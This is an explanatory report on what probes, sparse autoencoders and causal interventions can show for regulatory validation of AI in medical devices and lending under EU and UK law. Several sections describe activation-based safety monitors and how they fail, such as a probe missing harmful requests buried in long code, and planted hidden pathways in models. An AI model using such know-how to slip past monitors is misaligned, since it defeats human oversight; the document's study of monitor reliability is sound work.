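The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four classes under 22 rules based on characteristics such as invasiveness and intended purpose (Han and Ceross, *Measuring Cross-Jurisdictional Transfer of Medical Device Risk Concepts with Explainable AI*, 2026). Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls above the lowest class, so its maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has designated to assess devices.

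The regulation requires a clinical evaluation, in which the maker keeps collecting and assessing clinical data to confirm that the device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients. EU guidance from 2020 divides this evaluation into three parts for software. For the X-ray network, the maker would have to show that the output corresponds to a real clinical condition, that the software computes the output accurately and reliably, and that using it gives clinically meaningful results in the intended patients.

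The maker must also verify and validate the software according to the state of the art. The maker's file must describe the development process and summarize the tests, including those in simulated or actual use. A mechanistic finding could go in the file, perhaps to explain why the network fails on a certain kind of scan, but it would not replace the clinical data.

UK device law still rests largely on regulations from 2002, which do not require an account of a model's internals either. The software reform program that the MHRA set out in 2022 included a project called Glass Box, on how the opacity of AI affects safety and effectiveness. More recently, the MHRA has turned to generative AI. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that FDA and MHRA officials discussed better-suited rules at a conference in October 2026.

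### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act imposes its main duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating a person's creditworthiness. Annex I lists product laws, including the Medical Device Regulation. An AI device is high-risk if that regulation requires an outside body to assess it, so the X-ray network would qualify.

The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and banks use neural networks mainly for fraud detection. The Act's duties will therefore usually not apply to a bank's fraud network, and will fall mostly on bank models that have no activations to study. A lender that scores applicants with a neural network would be covered, but such lenders seem to be unusual.

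### Interpretation and oversight under Articles 13 and 14

Article 13 requires the provider, normally the company that develops the system, to make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Deployers are organizations that use the system, such as hospitals or banks. The provider's instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output.

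Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, avoid relying on it too readily, and override or stop it. The Act mentions interpretation tools as one thing to take into account but does not specify any.

How much the two articles require depends on what "interpret" means. On a modest reading, a radiologist can interpret a score of 0.8 if she knows that about 80% of similar patients with that score had pneumonia, and that the network is unreliable on portable scans. On a stricter reading, she would also need to know why this patient got this score. The modest reading seems more likely, because Article 13 ties interpretation to using the output appropriately and mentions explanatory features only where applicable. A maker could satisfy the modest reading with good testing and clear instructions.

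### The technical file

Providers must also compile the technical documentation described in Annex IV. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) quotes two of the annex's requirements from the Act as amended in July 2026. Providers must describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms (point 2(b)) and assess the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs (point 2(e)).

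Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability "the obvious source of such evidence". This probably overstates the requirement. Point 2(b) covers design specifications, the developers' main choices and what they designed the system to optimize. A provider could describe the general logic of the X-ray network by explaining that it is an image classifier with a certain architecture, trained on certain scans to minimize a certain error. The provider would not need to identify the circuit that detects a cloudy lung. For point 2(e), a provider might assess heatmaps, confidence scores or staff training and decide that these are enough.

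A provider may still want to include a circuit in the file, as more specific evidence than the Act requires. The finding would then need to hold up when someone else repeats the analysis, but in Mahale's experiment, statements derived from circuits often changed with the analyst's settings. Article 86 separately gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision about them.

### Who checks, and from when

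Before selling or using a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the provider does this itself, so a bank that builds its own scoring model would judge whether its own file is good enough, although its financial supervisor could examine the file later. For a medical device, the notified body checks these requirements as part of the usual device assessment. A device maker that relies on mechanistic evidence will therefore have to convince an outside reviewer, who may never have seen such evidence before.

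None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the legal reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amending regulation of that name, in force since July 27, 2026, delayed them by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for credit scoring (Annex III) and August 2, 2028 for medical devices (Annex I). A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

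The omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, so machinery law will be the main source of rules for AI in machines. Medical devices appear to remain in Section A, which would mean their makers have to meet the AI Act's requirements as well as those of the Medical Device Regulation. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate bill that would move devices to Section B too. Articles 13 and 14 would then no longer apply to devices directly, and any similar duties would have to come through device law.

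## What can a probe establish?

None of the rules described so far requires a probe, but a probe is probably the easiest mechanistic evidence for a bank or device maker to add to its file. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft replies to patients' messages and wants a probe that alerts a nurse when a message is urgent.

### Building a probe

The developers start with labeled examples, such as 2,000 old messages that nurses have marked urgent or routine. They run each message through the language model and record the activations at one layer, often at the last word fragment, by which point the model has processed the whole message. Each message becomes a list of several thousand numbers, x₁ to xₙ, with its label.

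They then fit a logistic regression, the method behind many credit scores. Here z is the weighted total, including a constant b, and p is the probe's score, between 0 and 1:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95. Fitting adjusts the probe's weights until urgent messages tend to score high and routine ones low. The language model's own weights stay the same.

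A probe with more weights than examples can fit its training messages perfectly by chance, so developers usually penalize large weights and test the probe on messages they held back. The held-back messages must not overlap with the training messages in ways that could inflate the probe's score. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to detect whether an answer to a medical exam question was correct. Each of the 500 questions appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They kept both versions on the same side of the train-test split, so the probes were not tested on questions they had trained on.

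The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (or AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen urgent message higher than a randomly chosen routine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On textbook-style questions, Mishra and colleagues' probes averaged 0.775 across four small language models. They picked the best layer using the test questions, which can inflate the result, though their main comparison held up when they chose the layer in two other ways.

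### Readable does not mean used

A successful probe shows that urgency is present in the activations, but not that the language model uses it when drafting a reply. The developers fitted the probe to the nurses' labels without looking at the replies, so they would have got the same probe even if no later layer used urgency.

Finding information in the activations is weak evidence by itself, because the words of the message contain that information too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. This is one reason to prefer linear probes. If a weighted sum can extract the information, later layers could plausibly extract it too, but a validator would still have to check that they do.

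A model's activations can also contain information that doesn't show up in its output. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) averaged a model's activations for sentences in which users described themselves as experts and subtracted the average for novices. They used the difference to score how "expert" the activations looked when a user asked a work question. Mentioning the user's race or gender shifted this score but largely left the reading level of the answers unchanged. A lender that found something similar would have a good reason to investigate, but not evidence that it was treating applicants differently by race or gender. To get that evidence, it would need to examine decisions, or change the activations and see whether the decisions changed.

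A failed probe establishes even less than a successful one. If a linear probe cannot predict applicants' race from the activations of a lender's network, the network may still represent race in a way that a weighted sum cannot capture, or the lender may have had too few examples to train the probe.

### Control tasks and confounded labels

Hewitt and Liang were concerned that a probe's accuracy might reflect the probe's own ability to learn more than it reflects the model's activations. They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model, with probes that sorted words into 45 grammatical categories such as nouns and verbs. For comparison, they created a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these assignments only by memorizing them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real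 task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network probe could have achieved most of its score by memorizing, even though the two probes were about equally accurate on the real task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticizes this one as unlike real language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one category in the control task. Researchers have since adapted the idea to other problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether activations from a given point in a model's written reasoning will work when patched into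 another run. Activations from earlier points worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels they had shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another, so they were detecting more than position.

A probe can have high selectivity even when the real labels are confounded, meaning that they coincide with something else, because a comparison with random labels cannot detect this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found clear confounding in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. The AI texts were more likely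 to end in a period and the human texts in a space. A single feature that fired mainly on punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82, although it had nothing to do with authorship.

The hospital could have the same problem if most of its urgent examples came from one clinic. It could compare the real probe with a control trained on labels shuffled within each clinic, but only if someone had identified the clinic as a possible confounder. It could also compare the probe with a classifier trained on the text alone. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this for probes that detect unsafe requests. The probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on a test set whose safe requests deliberately contained alarming words, though Tsatsos notes that the advantage depends on the test set.

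### From a good score to a working alarm

Suppose the hospital's probe passes these checks, and at the chosen threshold it has 95% sensitivity (it flags 95% of urgent messages) and 95% specificity (it leaves 95% of routine ones unflagged). The hospital receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 are urgent. The probe flags 190 of the urgent messages and misses 10. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 routine messages, which is 490 false alarms. Only 190 of the 680 flagged messages, or 28%, are urgent.

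The developers might not have expected this, because test sets often contain equal numbers of each kind. The table compares such a test set with the hospital's real messages, and adds a stricter threshold with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. All the figures are invented.

| Setting | Urgent messages flagged | Urgent messages missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
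| Test set: 100 urgent, 100 routine | 95 | 5 | 5 | 95% |
| Hospital: 200 urgent, 9,800 routine | 190 | 10 | 490 | 28% |
| Hospital, stricter threshold | 160 | 40 | 98 | 62% |

The last two rows could describe the same probe with the same AUROC. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks messages, so it doesn't determine the threshold or depend on how common urgent messages are. A validation file that reports only an AUROC of 0.98 leaves out how many urgent messages the hospital will miss and how many false alarms its nurses will read.

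Choosing the threshold means deciding how bad each kind of error is. Google DeepMind's probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and they wanted almost never to flag an ordinary user. A hospital would probably weight missed emergencies much more heavily. That weighting is a clinical decision, and the validator should be able to find out who made it and why.

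A hospital also cannot assume that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of urgency. Mishra and colleagues found an average gap of 0.34 between their probes' scores and the actual share of correct answers. A standard correction only reduced the gap to 0.135, while a well-calibrated classifier would usually be below 0.05. For one language model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of writing, so a threshold set on textbook prose could be useless on a doctor's abbreviated notes.

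### When the patients or the model change

A probe that works on one population may fail on another. Mishra and colleagues tested this by changing one thing at a time. AUROC fell by only 0.03 on medical specialties absent from training, and by about 0.10 when they rewrote the questions as patient messages, clinical notes or casual posts. On questions from a different medical exam, it fell by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60, which is close to guessing. Reformatting some of the new questions to resemble the old ones didn't help. By elimination, the researchers suspect that the drop came from how the new exam's wrong answers were written.

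They also tested the probes on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online. The probes scored about 0.69 on the two larger models, but only 0.61 and 0.54 on the two smaller ones. All four models were small by current standards, so probes may score higher on larger ones.

Other studies have found similar failures. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for grading language learners' proficiency did 37.9% worse on new collections of texts, apparently because they had relied on cues such as language and topic. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a plain linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of the attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones. It averaged its score over the whole prompt, so a brief harmful request inside a lot of code barely changed the result. A redesigned probe that used the highest-scoring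 short passage missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts, though it was also trained only on short ones.

When a probe fails on new data, the model may still contain the information the probe was trained to detect. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes for detecting unreliable answers did badly on new datasets, but fresh probes trained on each dataset did well. A hospital that wants to use a probe on a new group of patients should collect labels from that group and retrain the probe if necessary.

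Updating the language model can cause the same problem. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), probes mostly keep working when developers compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, but often become unreliable after further training. Tsatsos had better results with probes that detect unsafe requests, which lost at most 0.015 AUROC when applied unchanged to later versions of four models. But if every score rose by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same while the old threshold would produce more false alarms. The safest policy is to revalidate by default whenever the weights change, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* recommends.

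### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

A developer can also train a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations. Developers hope that a probe using 16 labeled features, such as "chest pain", will be easier to check and less likely to rely on accidental patterns than one using thousands of unlabeled numbers.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on features with logistic regression and other standard methods on 113 classification tasks, both under ordinary conditions and with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Adding feature probes to the methods a developer could choose from did not consistently improve results. On eight datasets where the test population differed from the training population, logistic regression generally did better than the feature probes. One feature that supposedly detected mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of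 0.99 in English but 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. It did not fire on the French phrase for "living room".

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Plain linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. Probes that used about 20 sparse autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Partly because of these results, the team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

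One explanation, from Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, is that sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly and so may lose some of the information a probe needs. Tests on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, support this. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), plain probes had an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms) of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on another artificial dataset, sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features while accounting for 71% of the variation in the activations. On real models, sparse autoencoders with partly random features scored as well on interpretability as fully trained ones. A validator should therefore give little weight to a feature's convincing name.

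*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports a contrary result. Goodfire tested probes that detect personal information in messages to the Japanese company's AI agents, and found that its sparse autoencoder probes generalized from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but the test was on a real product. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that such results need not contradict the negative ones, because the studies differ in their features, classifiers and baselines. The baseline can matter a great deal. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined features from every word of a text, the feature probes won on 19.6% of datasets, but on only 8.7% once the plain probes could also use every word.

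Sparse autoencoders seem more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Peng and colleagues argue that they are good for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are worse at detecting known ones. Smith and colleagues used them to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as text ending in brackets, which would have confounded the labels. A validator could use them to identify possible problems, then test each one by other means.

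### Features that miss their own concept

People usually name a feature by looking at texts on which it fires. This doesn't show them where the feature should have fired but did not. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then counted how often the feature fired on them. On average, features fired on 92% to 94% of the new texts in sparse autoencoders with about 65,000 features, and on 85% to 87% in those with about a million.

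Some features that appeared easy to interpret did much worse. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, so the texts themselves did not cause the failures. Tian and colleagues also left out rare features and those that did not fire reliably on shortened examples, which excluded 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders. The concepts that matter most in medicine may well be among the rare ones.

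One cause is absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has fired instead. A feature for chest pain might not fire on a message about angina. If a device maker's file cites an inactive "chest pain" feature as evidence that the model did not register chest pain, the validator should ask how often the feature fails to fire when chest pain is present. Lan and colleagues recommend checking this before claiming that a feature represents a concept.

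### Using a probe as a monitor

The hospital can validate the probe like any other classifier, by comparing its alarms with what happened to the patients. It can find out this way whether the probe catches urgent messages without knowing how the language model drafts its replies. In a comment on the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues that a probe used only to classify shouldn't count as interpretability. If he is right, the validator can rely on familiar methods, but the hospital can't cite the probe as evidence that it understands its language model.

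The probe still has to be better than the alternatives. It needs little extra compute, since the language model has already computed the activations, and it can raise an alarm before the model has written anything. But on the two larger models in Mishra and colleagues' study, the probe detected wrong answers no better than the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Combining methods can help. Kramár and colleagues reduced errors by having a language model recheck the cases where the probe was least certain, about 8% of the total.

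In US banking, a probe might be subject to more guidance than the system it monitors. For example, a probe on a customer service chatbot probably counts as a model under the April 2026 guidance, although the chatbot does not.

The hardest part of validating a monitor is finding the cases it misses. In the invented example, the probe leaves 9,320 messages unflagged, and 10 of them are urgent. If nurses reviewed 500 of these 9,320 at random, they would more likely than not find no urgent ones and might conclude that the probe misses nothing. The hospital would learn more by looking up the patients who later needed emergency care and checking whether the probe had flagged their messages.

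## What can changing a model's internal state establish?

Causal interventions can test whether a model uses the information in its activations, which a probe cannot do. They give stronger evidence, but people often draw conclusions that the experiments do not support.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose a lender uses a language model to read mortgage applications and answer "approve" or "deny". Just before answering, the model computes a score for each word. Let S be the approve score minus the deny score, so the model approves when S is above zero.

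Ablation removes one component's contribution. If a is the component's activation on an application x, and a₀ is a neutral replacement, then:

effect of the component = S(x) − S(x, with a replaced by a₀)

The replacement value can be zero or the component's average over many applications. The average is often safer because some components are never close to zero in normal use.

For activation patching, the clean input might be a strong application, and the altered input the same application with several missed payments added. After copying a component's activation from the clean run into the altered one, the researcher calculates how much of the difference this restores:

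share restored = (S_patched − S_altered) / (S_clean − S_altered)

In an invented example, S is 2.0 on the clean application and −1.0 on the altered one. Patching one component raises S to 1.1, which restores 2.1 points of the 3.0-point difference, or 70%.

Steering adds a direction v to the activations h at some layer:

h_steered = h + αv

The direction is often the average difference in activations between two groups of inputs. A multiplier α of 1 then shifts the activations by roughly as much as the two groups naturally differ, and an α of 40 shifts them forty times as far.

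### What a 70% result means

The patching result shows that this component affects the decision on this pair of applications, since the researcher changed nothing else. If the result holds for several hundred pairs, the validator can say that the component usually affects the decision when missed payments turn an approval into a denial.

The result does not mean that the component is responsible for 70% of the effect. Another component might restore 60%, because components feed into one another and their shares don't have to add up to 100%. The figure also depends on the measure. Counting only the two answers, the probability of "approve" is 88% when S is 2.0, 27% when S is −1.0 and 75% when S is 1.1, so the same patch restores 79% of the effect when measured in probabilities. Measured in decisions, the patch restores the whole effect, because "approve" is again the more likely answer. Lan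 and colleagues warn that switching between measures like these can change which components rank as most important.

The choice of altered input can also affect the result. A researcher who changed the applicant's income instead of adding missed payments might find a different component. Lan and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the experiment with several kinds of altered prompt and reporting how much the results vary.

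A claim about a circuit is bigger because it covers a whole set of components. Lan and colleagues describe a further check, in which removing any one component should make the circuit match the model's behavior less well. This excludes unnecessary components, but a different set might also pass, and separate teams have published conflicting accounts of the same behavior. Ablation can also miss a component that matters, since later components sometimes compensate for its loss.

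### A mortgage model with equal approval rates

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used steering to study race in mortgage decisions. Both work at the Bank of England, but the paper is a preliminary draft and doesn't represent the Bank's views. They created 1,500 pairs of US mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. They gave the applications to Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, and restricted its answer to A for approve or B for deny.

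The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. It decided only 22 pairs differently, approving the applicant with the White-associated name in 12 and the one with the Black-associated name in 10. Its confidence did not differ significantly between the groups either.

Tripathy and Buckmann then averaged the difference between the two groups' activations at each layer. The length of this average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Much of the growth seems to come from activations getting larger in general, because the difference was about 1% of the size of a typical activation both at layer 24, where it starts to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks.

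The steering tests used 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. For those 32, steering shifted the model's internal state toward the Black average by adding the difference between the two groups' averages, multiplied by up to 40. At layers 18 to 24, the highest multiplier turned almost all of these approvals into denials. Steering had little effect in early and late layers.

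The late-layer difference might therefore have been accumulated noise. To test this, Tripathy and Buckmann took the differences from four late layers and added them at layer 24, where the model was sensitive to steering. The difference from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a multiplier of only 10. They concluded that the late layers still carry information that could affect the decision, but that the model has learned not to use it there.

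Steering in the other direction had much less effect. Steering applications with Black-associated names toward the White average reversed few decisions, whether the model had first approved or denied them. Steering denied applications with White-associated names toward the Black average also produced few approvals.

Two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also had similar approval rates for both groups and internal differences that grew across layers. But the asymmetry was reversed in Qwen, where steering was most effective on applications with Black-associated names and worked in later layers. Steering made Llama incoherent. The prompt asked for A or B, but the combined probability of those two answers fell below half.

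As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were smaller and reversed far fewer approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann also report that prompting and further training can make the model discriminate.

They could not trace the signal to sparse autoencoder features. They searched four layers for features that differed between the two groups, but none they found had a meaning connected with race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small.

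Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different concept in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, which used an autoencoder with 131,072 features on an earlier Gemma model. Increasing a single "Risk Aversion" feature gradually shifted the model's choice from a risky investment to a safe one. To check for side effects, they also offered the model two projects with equal risk but different values. A more cautious investor should still choose the more valuable project, and the model did so at every steering strength tested. A similar check would make the mortgage study more convincing, such as testing whether the race vector also changes answers to questions where race could not matter.

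### Activations the model would never produce

At layer 24, a multiplier of 40 adds a vector about 40% as large as the activation. Changing the name on an application shifts the activation by about 1%. The reversals may therefore come from a state the model never reaches in use.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often produce unnatural activations. Even copying values from natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and every natural activation lies within a distance of 1 from zero. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. But if a researcher combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is unnatural because it lies 1.41 from zero.

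Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. The output may then change as the researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works. Grant and colleagues point out that the harm depends on what the researcher is claiming. How the intervention works may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model's output, but it should matter to a validator who cites the intervention as evidence of the model's normal reasoning.

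Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect when an intervention succeeds through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions had worked through them. On a task that involved choosing between "he" and "she", two standard measures of how far a changed activation lies from natural ones did worse than chance at detecting these interventions, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, because the misleading successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A small shift therefore doesn't guarantee that an intervention worked through the normal mechanism.

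Their results for unmodified models were more reassuring. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on unusual activity in later layers. However, when every neuron in a planted pathway stayed within its normal range, the detector they used caught no more than 2.6% of the misleading successes. They also used multipliers no larger than 5, so the result provides some reassurance about ordinary patching but very little about a multiplier of 40.

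The best evidence on large multipliers comes from Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They steered a Qwen model to put verbs in the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the natural difference in activations between a prompt with correct examples and one with scrambled examples. These vectors produced 54% and 82% of the effect of copying the correct prompt's activations into every remaining layer, while vectors of natural size produced about 1% and 2%. Shih et al. tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so results may differ in other settings.

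Shih and colleagues also tried other vectors of the same length. In Llama these had little effect, so the direction clearly mattered. In Qwen, a vector made for a different task worked slightly better than the intended one. This is a problem for the mortgage study's placebo test, which used same-race vectors that were shorter than the race vector. They may have reversed fewer decisions simply because they changed the model's internal state less. Scaling them to the race vector's length would make the test fairer. The cross-layer result has a similar weakness. The difference vector at layer 46 is much longer than the one at layer 24, so a multiplier of 10 may have changed the internal state more than it appears.

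The asymmetry is better evidence that the vector's direction matters. Steering toward the White average adds a vector of the same length in the opposite direction. If adding any vector of that length caused denials, this steering should also have made the model deny Black-associated applicants it had previously approved, but it mostly didn't.

The race vector may happen to point partly toward the letter B, which could explain this. When Shih and colleagues changed which label stood for which answer, part of the steering effect stayed with the old label. Swapping A and B in the mortgage experiment would show whether the same thing happened there. Many of the denied applicants may also have been so far below the approval threshold that steering of this strength could not get them approved.

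Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model to write down the state of a puzzle after each move, then edited its internal value for one state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases for one version of the puzzle and 91% for another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match. A lender could similarly edit its lending model's internal value for income from $50,000 to $100,000. If the model uses that value, it should now approve a $300,000 loan but still deny a $900,000 one.

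Researchers can also try to keep their interventions realistic. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes steering that follows the curved region where a model's natural activations lie, instead of moving in a straight line. Or they can compare interventions that disturb the model equally. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the activations at two neighboring positions in the text were equally close to their clean values before patching. Patching one restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the other restored none, so general disruption could not explain the effect.

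### What a fair-lending reviewer could conclude

A reviewer who wants to know whether the mortgage model treats applicants differently by race should start with the 1,500 pairs. Changing the name produces the internal difference at its natural size, and the approval rates hardly changed. The test can't rule out a small gap, because by a standard calculation the results are consistent with anything from about 0.5 percentage points in favor of applicants with Black-associated names to about 0.75 points against them. It also used only one prompt and invented applicants.

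The steering results are a reason not to rely too heavily on the paired test. The model's activations still differ with the applicant's name, and shifting them far enough along that difference can change the model's decisions. A new prompt or an update might also change them. The reviewer could reasonably ask the bank to repeat the paired test with the prompt it uses in practice and more borderline applicants, and again after each update. The steering results alone would not justify a finding that the bank had refused anyone because of race.

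Fuentes and Mueller's hiring study leaves a similar gap. Steering Gemma-2-9B away from its "expert" direction cut the share of candidates the model would hire from 78.4% to 52.7%. Race also shifts activations along this direction, so it could plausibly affect hiring decisions this way. Showing that it does would require applying a shift as small as the one race causes and checking whether decisions change.

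Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that adding demographic vectors at critical layers does not systematically change outcomes. Almost any model might fail this test if the vectors could be scaled up without limit, because adding a large enough vector will change most outputs. A workable requirement would limit the scaling based on how much activations vary among real applicants, and would include comparison vectors of the same length.

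### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

An intervention shows what happened on the inputs that someone tested. A few researchers have tried to obtain guarantees that reach further. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a language model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them and let the remaining layers run as usual. If this patched model still predicts text well, the autoencoder has kept most of what the later layers need. Their certificate is an upper limit on the original model's average error, R(M), over all text of the same kind:

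R(M) ≤ R̂ + ε̂ + Δη̂ + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ) / 2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ) / 2N)

Here R̂ is the patched model's measured error when it uses only features that appeared in an earlier calibration sample. ε̂ is the average gap between the original model's error and the patched model's, and η̂ is the share of test texts that needed a feature missing from the calibration sample. Δ is the width of the range in which errors can fall, N is the number of test texts, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The last two terms allow for sampling error and shrink as N grows.

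For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 texts and a δ of 5%, the patched model's error was 6.21 bits. Adding 0.92 for the gap, 0.05 for missing features and 0.75 for sampling error gives a limit of about 7.92 bits. Random guessing would give an error of 16.97 bits, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count any limit below that as informative.

This is a weak standard. At the same layer, the patched model and the original agreed on the most likely next word fragment only 67% of the time. At the four layers tested from 4 to 16, even unlimited data would not have brought the limit below the level of random guessing.

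The certificate assumes that the model and autoencoder stay fixed, and that the test texts are independent random draws from the population it covers. Next year's mortgage applicants are not a random draw from this year's, so a bank's certificate could stop being valid without anyone noticing. The experiments also measured the prediction of ordinary web text, a very different task from making loan decisions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that the certificate does not cover what individual features mean or their causal role, so an autoencoder could pass even if someone had mislabeled its "missed payments" feature.

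### Proofs about very small models

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that a model is accurate, using an account of its internals to shorten the proof. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can check all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

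The researchers then found that the models give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. A proof that used part of this explanation needed about 4 million times less computation than checking every input, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Another proof was about 16 times shorter than the first but guaranteed only 70.2%.

The guarantee fell because a proof has to cover the most damaging values that the unexplained parts of the model could take, whereas an ablation test might replace those parts with their average values. These worst-case errors compound from one component to the next, and in a larger model they can quickly make the guarantee useless.

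Compact proofs are therefore a demanding test of an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which a more faithful explanation should give a higher guaranteed accuracy and a shorter proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) supports this in small models that learned abstract arithmetic. It reports that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee without lengthening the proof.

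The same paper proposes deriving each proof from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once, instead of writing it by hand. The researchers tried this on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They obtained informative limits for some individual layers, but the errors were too large for a useful guarantee about the whole model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has the narrower goal of attaching provable guarantees to the circuits that an automated search finds.

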